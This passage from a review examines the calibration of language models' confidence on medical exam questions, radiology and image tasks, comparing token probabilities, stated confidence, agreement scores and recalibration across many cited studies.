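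Wagner and Abend argue that a language model's token probabilities should not be read as the probability of disease. If 100 patients each have a 15% risk, a model trained to give the best answer should say "no" to all of them, so the token probability of "yes" should be near 0, even if the model could work out the risk. Tuning from human feedback encourages this because it rewards individual replies, and always giving the best reply earns the most reward. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites earlier findings that pretrained models have calibrated knowledge of what they know, but that their token probabilities become less calibrated after such tuning.

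Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state the probability, because the accurate reply to that question is the probability itself. They acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too. Their argument is a good reason not to read token probabilities directly as confidence, but it does not rule out recalibrating them if they rank patients well.

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this on records from 660 hospital patients. Pre-test probability is the chance, before a diagnostic test, that a patient has a disease. The researchers turned vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked two models about sepsis (which 43% of the patients had), irregular heartbeat (16%) and heart failure (11%).

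One study extracted a probability from language models in three ways: from the tokens for "yes" and "no", from a stated percentage, and from a classifier trained on the models' activations. The first two ranked patients no better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.509. The third came closest in performance to a conventional classifier trained on the patients' data. That comparison favours the trained classifiers, because the language models had no examples from the hospital.

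The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. Gao and colleagues do not explain this narrow range, which may come from a fault in how they normalised the scores. The token method still had an ECE of 0.07 for sepsis, lower than the conventional classifier's 0.09. Its nearly constant prediction of 0.33 was fairly close to the 43% prevalence of sepsis. For the two rarer conditions, the ECE was between 0.18 and 0.25.

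The stated percentages depended heavily on the prompt. For heart failure, one model's ECE was 0.77, and adding the patient's sex to the description lowered it to 0.01. Because the prevalence was 11%, the average stated risk must have been at least 66% before the change and between 10% and 12% after it. The lower ECE looks excellent, but a probability that changes this much when one detail is added to the prompt is hard to trust.

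Doctors find these estimates difficult too. In 2023, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* reported a pneumonia case with a reference probability of 25% to 42% before testing. A language model's median estimate was 72%, and the clinicians' was 80%.

Researchers can also check whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) collects both the probability a model gives for a condition and the diagnostic action it chooses. If a model orders a scan for a patient it gives a 10% risk but not for a similar patient it gives a 30% risk, its stated probabilities are probably not guiding its decisions.

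### Who decides whether a written answer is correct?

A computer can check a multiple-choice answer against the key. For a written answer, a grader (a doctor or another model) has to decide whether "clot in the right lung" matches "pulmonary embolism", and whether a partly right answer counts as correct.

Grading errors distort the reliability diagram, as wrong labels do. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability a, the measured accuracy is

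0.90 × a + 0.05 × (1 − a).

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured accuracy of 0.86 on answers with a confidence of 0.95, and 0.31 on answers with a confidence of 0.30, so it would look overconfident at the top of the scale and calibrated near the bottom. Agreement scores need a second judgment of this kind, because someone has to decide which replies give the same diagnosis before counting them.

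Researchers often avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, but this narrows the test. The ultrasound study described next excluded 236 of its 330 quiz cases because they were not multiple choice.

### Stated, repeated and combined confidence on ultrasound cases

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave the remaining 94 cases to four models, 20 times each, and asked for a confidence with every answer. They also tested a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of replies that chose each option by the average confidence stated in those replies. The highest result is the model's confidence. In the embolism example, if the average confidence in the 14 replies is 90%, the hybrid score is 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63.

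Each cell shows the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, followed by the ECE.

| Confidence score | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5-Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the first reply | 0.532 / 0.208 | 0.719 / 0.176 | 0.706 / 0.340 | 0.597 / 0.468 |
| Stated, averaged over replies | 0.661 / 0.216 | 0.659 / 0.172 | 0.636 / 0.284 | 0.592 / 0.436 |
| Majority share | 0.790 / 0.168 | 0.740 / 0.206 | 0.668 / 0.304 | 0.577 / 0.413 |
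| Entropy score | 0.779 / 0.119 | 0.755 / 0.140 | 0.671 / 0.266 | 0.576 / 0.377 |
| Hybrid | 0.826 / 0.122 | 0.767 / 0.098 | 0.676 / 0.192 | 0.629 / 0.356 |

The hybrid had the highest AUROC for three of the four models and the lowest ECE for three. The AUROC gains over the majority share were small, and the intervals overlapped widely.

Part of the improvement in ECE is arithmetic, because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number, which helps any overconfident model. GPT-4o's majority answers were right in 47% of cases. If all its calibration error was overconfidence, its majority share averaged about 0.88 and its stated confidence about 0.90. Their product is about 0.80, which would bring the ECE down to about 0.33 even if combining them added no information about which answers were right. The hybrid's reported ECE was 0.356. Han and colleagues did not compare the hybrid with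 a recalibrated version of the simpler scores.

They also devised the hybrid using the same 94 cases and recommend testing it on others. With so few cases, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.10, depending on how its confidences spread over the ten bins, so GPT-5's ECE of 0.098 may be mostly noise.

Collecting repeated answers is also slow. Twenty replies from GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case, compared with just over a minute for one reply. Han and colleagues found that about ten replies were enough for stable results.

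### Guided deferral on clinical reports

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, combined the probability a language model stated with one derived from its activations. Their system reads a medical report, decides whether it describes a given disorder, and passes uncertain cases to a person with the main reasons for and against. Both are probabilities that the disorder is present, whereas Han and colleagues measured confidence in the answer.

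The combined prediction is the average of two probabilities. The model, which has 13 billion parameters, writes the first in its reply. A small neural network trained on labelled reports computes the second from the activations of the model's last layer, averaged over the whole reply.

The researchers tested the system on 100 spinal MRI reports, checking each for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine. This gave 1,800 yes-or-no questions, of which 540 formed the test set. About 95% of the 1,800 answers were "no". The last column of the table summarises the system's accuracy on the cases it still answers as it defers more of the uncertain ones, and the best possible value is 1.

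| Source of the probability | F1 | ECE | Accuracy under deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the reply | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.988 |
| Activations | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.997 |

Averaging the stated probabilities with the activation-based ones gave the best classifications but much worse calibration than using the activations alone. The average's ECE of 0.14 is halfway between the ECEs of the two methods. The stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.27, and since only about 5% of the answers were positive, they must have averaged at least 0.22, which greatly overstates the risk. Averaging keeps half of this error. Recalibrating the stated probabilities first might have kept the better classifications without the calibration error, but the study did not test this.

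The ECE of 0.01 should be read with some caution, because always predicting 5% would also give an ECE near 0 on these data. Strong and colleagues address this with a score in which 30% of each bin's weight comes from an equal split across bins. The order stayed the same on this score, with errors of 0.08 for the activations, 0.16 for the average and 0.23 for the stated probability. The 540 questions came from only about 30 reports, so they are not independent.

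In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, answered the 30 most uncertain questions. When a participant disagreed with the model, the system showed the model's reasoning and let the participant change the answer. Every participant became more accurate, and participants were more likely to switch when the model was right. The study had no group that learned only that the model disagreed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing the reasoning and how much from getting a second opinion.

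## How well does language models' confidence match their accuracy on clinical questions?

On medical questions, most language models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The gap tends to be smaller in larger and newer models, but even a model with a small gap may report nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Most published studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, which are older than those in use in December 2026.

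### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models about 2,500 questions from US medical licensing exams. The models ranged from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, to GPT-4o, and the newest were from 2024. The prompt asked for only an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer letter.

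Every model typically stated a confidence of 90 or more, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o. The probability a model assigned to its answer letter separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
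| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. A constant confidence of 0.89, the model's accuracy, would score 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.098, so its stated confidence was no better than a constant. Small models did far worse. Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence scored 0.42, against 0.25 for a constant equal to its accuracy, and Gemma 2-9b scored 0.35 even with token probabilities.

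Token probabilities were more useful than stated confidence for choosing which answers to check. The cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers rounds to 100%. About 72% of its answers were above the cut-off, and 98% of those were right, compared with 66% of the rest. Checking the other 28% would have caught about 87% of the errors. With stated confidence, catching 74% of the errors would have meant checking 38% of the answers. The results for both methods are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions.

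These results also show that the token probabilities were not calibrated. An answer with a probability of 0.99 fell below the cut-off, and answers below the cut-off were right only 66% of the time.

Users of newer models often cannot get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini for this reason, and OpenAI does not supply token probabilities for GPT-5. Gu and colleagues report in *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (2026), an AMIA conference abstract, that calibration has improved as models have developed and that implicit confidence is calibrated at least as well as stated confidence, but they give no figures.

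### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. They had each model explain and give its answer, then asked in a second prompt for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

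| Model | Released | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2025 | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Each ECE is an average over the 20 specialties, with 100 questions in each, so sampling noise raises it. Even a calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.02 if it stated 90% confidence every time, and about 0.04 if its answers were spread over three confidence bins. The ECEs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but GPT-4o's is too large for noise to explain.

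The average ECE across the six models was 0.041 for skin questions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that answers in social and preventive medicine may be more ambiguous, but they did not control for difficulty. All six models answered the same 100 questions per specialty, so a few badly worded questions could raise every model's ECE.

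*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test without a medical focus, includes some later models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 0.760 and a Brier score of 0.103, well below the 0.182 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 0.760. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.251, no better than the 0.244 it would have scored by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy. Newer models are not always well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 0.086, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344.

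Developers' own health reports mostly measure the quality of replies rather than calibration. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. OpenAI also reports that the share of health replies with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports scores on HealthBench, which it revised in September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration. HealthBench grades replies against criteria written by physicians. A model could improve on all of these measures while its stated confidence matched its accuracy no better than before.

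### Recalibration in English and Arabic

Recalibration can correct confidence that is too high or too low, but the result is useful only if the model's scores already separate right answers from wrong ones. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, shows both outcomes. The study tested two open 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, Qwen2.5 and Jais, which its developers adapted for Arabic. The models answered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from a different collection. Confidence was the probability a model gave to its chosen answer letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the listed options summed to 1.

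| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.561 | 0.948 | 0.386 | 8.7 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.430 | 0.916 | 0.486 | 10.9 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 0.369 | 0.611 | 0.242 | 3.4 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 5.7 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Qwen gave a confidence above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions and got 65.6% of those right. Scaling with a temperature of 8.7 spreads out these nearly identical values. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.39 and 0.9999 becomes 0.52. After scaling, Qwen's confidence on English questions ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, and accuracy mostly rose with it. When Qwen answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its error rate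 fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

Scaling also reduced Jais's ECE to 0.042, but mostly by moving its confidence close to its overall accuracy. On the Arabic questions, 98% of its scaled confidences fell into two bins, centred near 0.27 and 0.33. Answering only the 20% of questions where it was most confident still left an error rate of 54.3%, down from 69.2%.

Jais's choices also depended on how Mariya extracted them from the model's probabilities. When Mariya added the probabilities of the Latin and Arabic letters for each option, Jais chose C on 59.6% of the Arabic questions, although C was right on only 23.7%. With Latin letters alone, that share fell to 28.5%. The answer changed on more than a third of the questions, but accuracy only moved from 30.8% to 29.7%, so many of Jais's answers were probably close to guesses.

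This weakness shows in the size of the models' prediction sets. To include the right answer 90% of the time, Qwen's sets needed an average of 2.5 of the four options in English. Two-thirds of Jais's Arabic sets listed every option. These results don't show that Arabic itself causes worse calibration, because the English and Arabic question collections differ in subject, level and number of options.

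### Warnings and missing answers

Doctors often have incomplete information, while exam questions usually contain enough to answer them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate doctors' incomplete information using 500 MedMCQA questions. They tested GPT-5 and four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

On the unaltered questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 83%. GPT-4o was overconfident, with an average of 0.91 and an accuracy of 78%, and Mistral was more so, with an average of 0.99 and only half its answers correct. GPT-5's accuracy was 91% in Boie and colleagues' study, which used the same question bank but balanced the specialties and asked for an explanation first. The same model's results can therefore vary considerably with the test conditions.

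The researchers then added warnings, such as that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.90. The warnings removed no facts and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead interpret these small drops as a failure to take account of uncertainty.

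In a harder test, "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" replaced the correct option. The table leaves out LLaMA-3 because the paper reports more confident errors for it than total errors.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong, with confidence above 0.8 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 0.87 |
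| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | 1.00 |

GPT-5 chose the safe option half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors. It was highly confident in 23% of its wrong choices, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Its lower confidence would have warned a user in many of the cases where it should have declined to answer.

The low rates of declining are harder to interpret. The question still contained all its clinical details and only the right answer was missing from the list, so the option "insufficient information" was not really true. A model that recognised the disease might reasonably have rejected it and chosen the closest diagnosis available. An option such as "none of these" would have tested the ability to decline more fairly.

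### Answers to patients about radiology reports

Patients can now often read their own radiology reports online, and many ask a chatbot to explain them. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 patient questions from 200 reports. GPT-4o mini (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Grok 4 (2025) answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers.

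| Model | Accurate and complete | Inadequate answers among those with confidence 8 or more | Serious errors with confidence 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 94.9% | 5.0% | 7 of 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.8% | 5.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 16.1% | 106 of 113 |

Confident replies were inadequate at nearly the same rate as all replies, so high confidence was almost no help in judging whether an answer was adequate. The correlation between confidence and grade was at most 0.124. The expected calibration error (ECE) might still have looked acceptable, because GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a confidence of 9. If a 9 means 90%, that is close to the model's accuracy of 83.9%.

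Low scores from Claude were more informative. Judging from the paper's rates, only about 3% or 4% of Claude's answers scored below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Reviewing those answers would have been worthwhile, although it would have missed the other 16.

Grading errors may also have weakened the measured link between confidence and accuracy. Radiologists checked a random sample of 1,200 answers and accepted 102 (8.5%) that the automatic grader had marked down. The grader marked down only about 9% of all 12,000 answers, so if the sample was representative, many of the recorded failures were acceptable answers. In another abstract at the AMIA meeting, ten language models were tested as graders of details extracted from clinical papers. The best agreement score was 0.209, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

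### Questions about images

The same pattern appears when the question comes with a scan. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* measured confidence as agreement among 20 replies. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version (65.1% vs. 56.2%), but its average confidence was also higher (0.95 vs. 0.86), and its ECE was only slightly lower (0.307 vs. 0.316).

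Platt scaling greatly reduced this error but could not improve the AUROC. The researchers therefore added a second signal that measures whether the answer was grounded in the image. Methods of this kind alter the image and compare the model's outputs before and after. If the outputs hardly change, the model may be relying on the wording of the question. Adding this signal raised the AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions. On closed questions, the margin between "yes" and "no" was a better signal.

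Medical training does not reliably improve calibration. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on 1,179 closed questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had an average ECE of 0.443, compared with 0.327 and 0.277 for the two general models. They suggest that medical fine-tuning may harm calibration. But the other medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest ECE of the four, at 0.256, and the models differ in more than their medical training.

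They also tried questioning the models further. One prompt threatened punishment for confident mistakes, and later ones challenged the answer or asked for an explanation. A second language model then read the exchange and assigned a new confidence. The full procedure lowered LLaVA-Med's ECE to 0.262, but its AUROC rose only from 0.495 to 0.551. The threat alone lowered the ECE by less than 0.02.

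### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Several teams have tried to build calibrated confidence into the model. *Just how sure are you?* trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each question had four versions, which paired either the real image or a black one with either the original options or a shuffled set with new wrong options. The researchers drew ten replies per version and used the share of correct replies as the target for the model's stated confidence. One extra loss encouraged confidence to fall as much as accuracy did when the black image replaced the real one. Another discouraged the model's answers from drifting away from the original model's.

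The table gives MedGemma's accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order. ConfTuner is an earlier training method, and both methods used only OmniMedVQA for training.

| Question set | Original model | ConfTuner | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.705 / 0.146 / 0.628 | 0.693 / 0.074 / 0.708 | 0.805 / 0.184 / 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.455 / 0.445 / 0.533 | 0.436 / 0.299 / 0.583 | 0.463 / 0.097 / 0.640 |
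| MedXpertQA | 0.238 / 0.656 / 0.486 | 0.218 / 0.561 / 0.507 | 0.234 / 0.184 / 0.514 |

ConfTuner lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points. The new method changed accuracy by less than 1 point on the two unfamiliar sets but raised it by 10 points on OmniMedVQA, probably because the model learned that set's style of question as well as how confident to be.

The new method's ECE on OmniMedVQA was worse than the original model's, and its own design may be the reason. One loss pulls confidence towards the true chance p of being right, and an "anchor" loss pulls it towards 0.5. With weights λ and 1 − λ, the two together are lowest at a confidence of

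λ × p + (1 − λ) × 0.5.

When the researchers trained on PMC-VQA instead, they chose λ = 0.7. An answer with a 90% chance of being right should then get a confidence of 0.78, and one with a 20% chance should get 0.29. Recalibrating afterwards could remove this bias, because the formula still gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right.

On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the lower ECE brought little practical benefit. The AUROC of 0.514 is close to chance, and the Brier score of 0.257 is worse than the 0.179 the model would get by giving its overall accuracy, 0.234, as its confidence on every question.

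Training a separate confidence estimator can provide confidence scores without reducing the model's accuracy. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) freezes a medical image model, so its answers cannot change, and trains an estimator on the model's internal states from before and after it answers. The method works only for people with access to the model's internals.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence in a whole report or in each sentence, so that a radiologist can check those with low confidence. When the training target is the generated report's similarity to a reference report, a calibrated confidence of 0.80 means an expected similarity of 0.80, not an 80% chance that the report is free of errors.

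### Why exams are a weak guide to consultations

Listing the possible answers makes a question easier and limits how a model can go wrong. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, mid-sized models' stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.243 on closed questions and 0.419 on open ones. *MTDiag* (2026) cites a review of 39 clinical tests in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions but about 45% on diagnostic tasks closer to practice. A model recalibrated on questions it gets right 90% of the time would have an average confidence of about 0.90. If it kept that confidence on tasks it gets right 45% of the time, it would be overconfident by about 0.45.

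A model's training data may also include old exam questions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.92, and it answers 60 of them correctly because it has memorised the questions. If it gets 32 of the other 40 right, it looks perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy on new questions is 80%. To check for this, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports calibration on the Spanish residency exam separately for older papers and for the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after all four tested models were released.

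Long replies are also harder to score. A third abstract at the AMIA meeting used the spread of token probabilities to predict serious failures in 103 open-ended healthcare cases. The AUROC was 0.605, far below the 0.87 that GPT-4o's token probabilities reached for the answer letters on exam questions, although the models and tasks differed.

Evidence also emerges gradually during a consultation, so a model's confidence should depend on what it has learned so far. Ren and colleagues tested open-ended diagnosis by giving models increasing amounts of information and comparing confidence with correctness as the information accumulated. Their method, MedConf, retrieves medical text to build a symptom profile for the diagnosis, labels the patient's findings as supporting, missing or contradictory, and combines them into a weighted score. A missing finding can therefore lower the confidence even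 if the model's wording sounds certain.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models in general. It trains an estimator to predict, before the model answers, how likely the model is to succeed with the evidence available so far. An estimator trained only on questions that come with complete evidence, as exam questions usually do, did worse on every measure.
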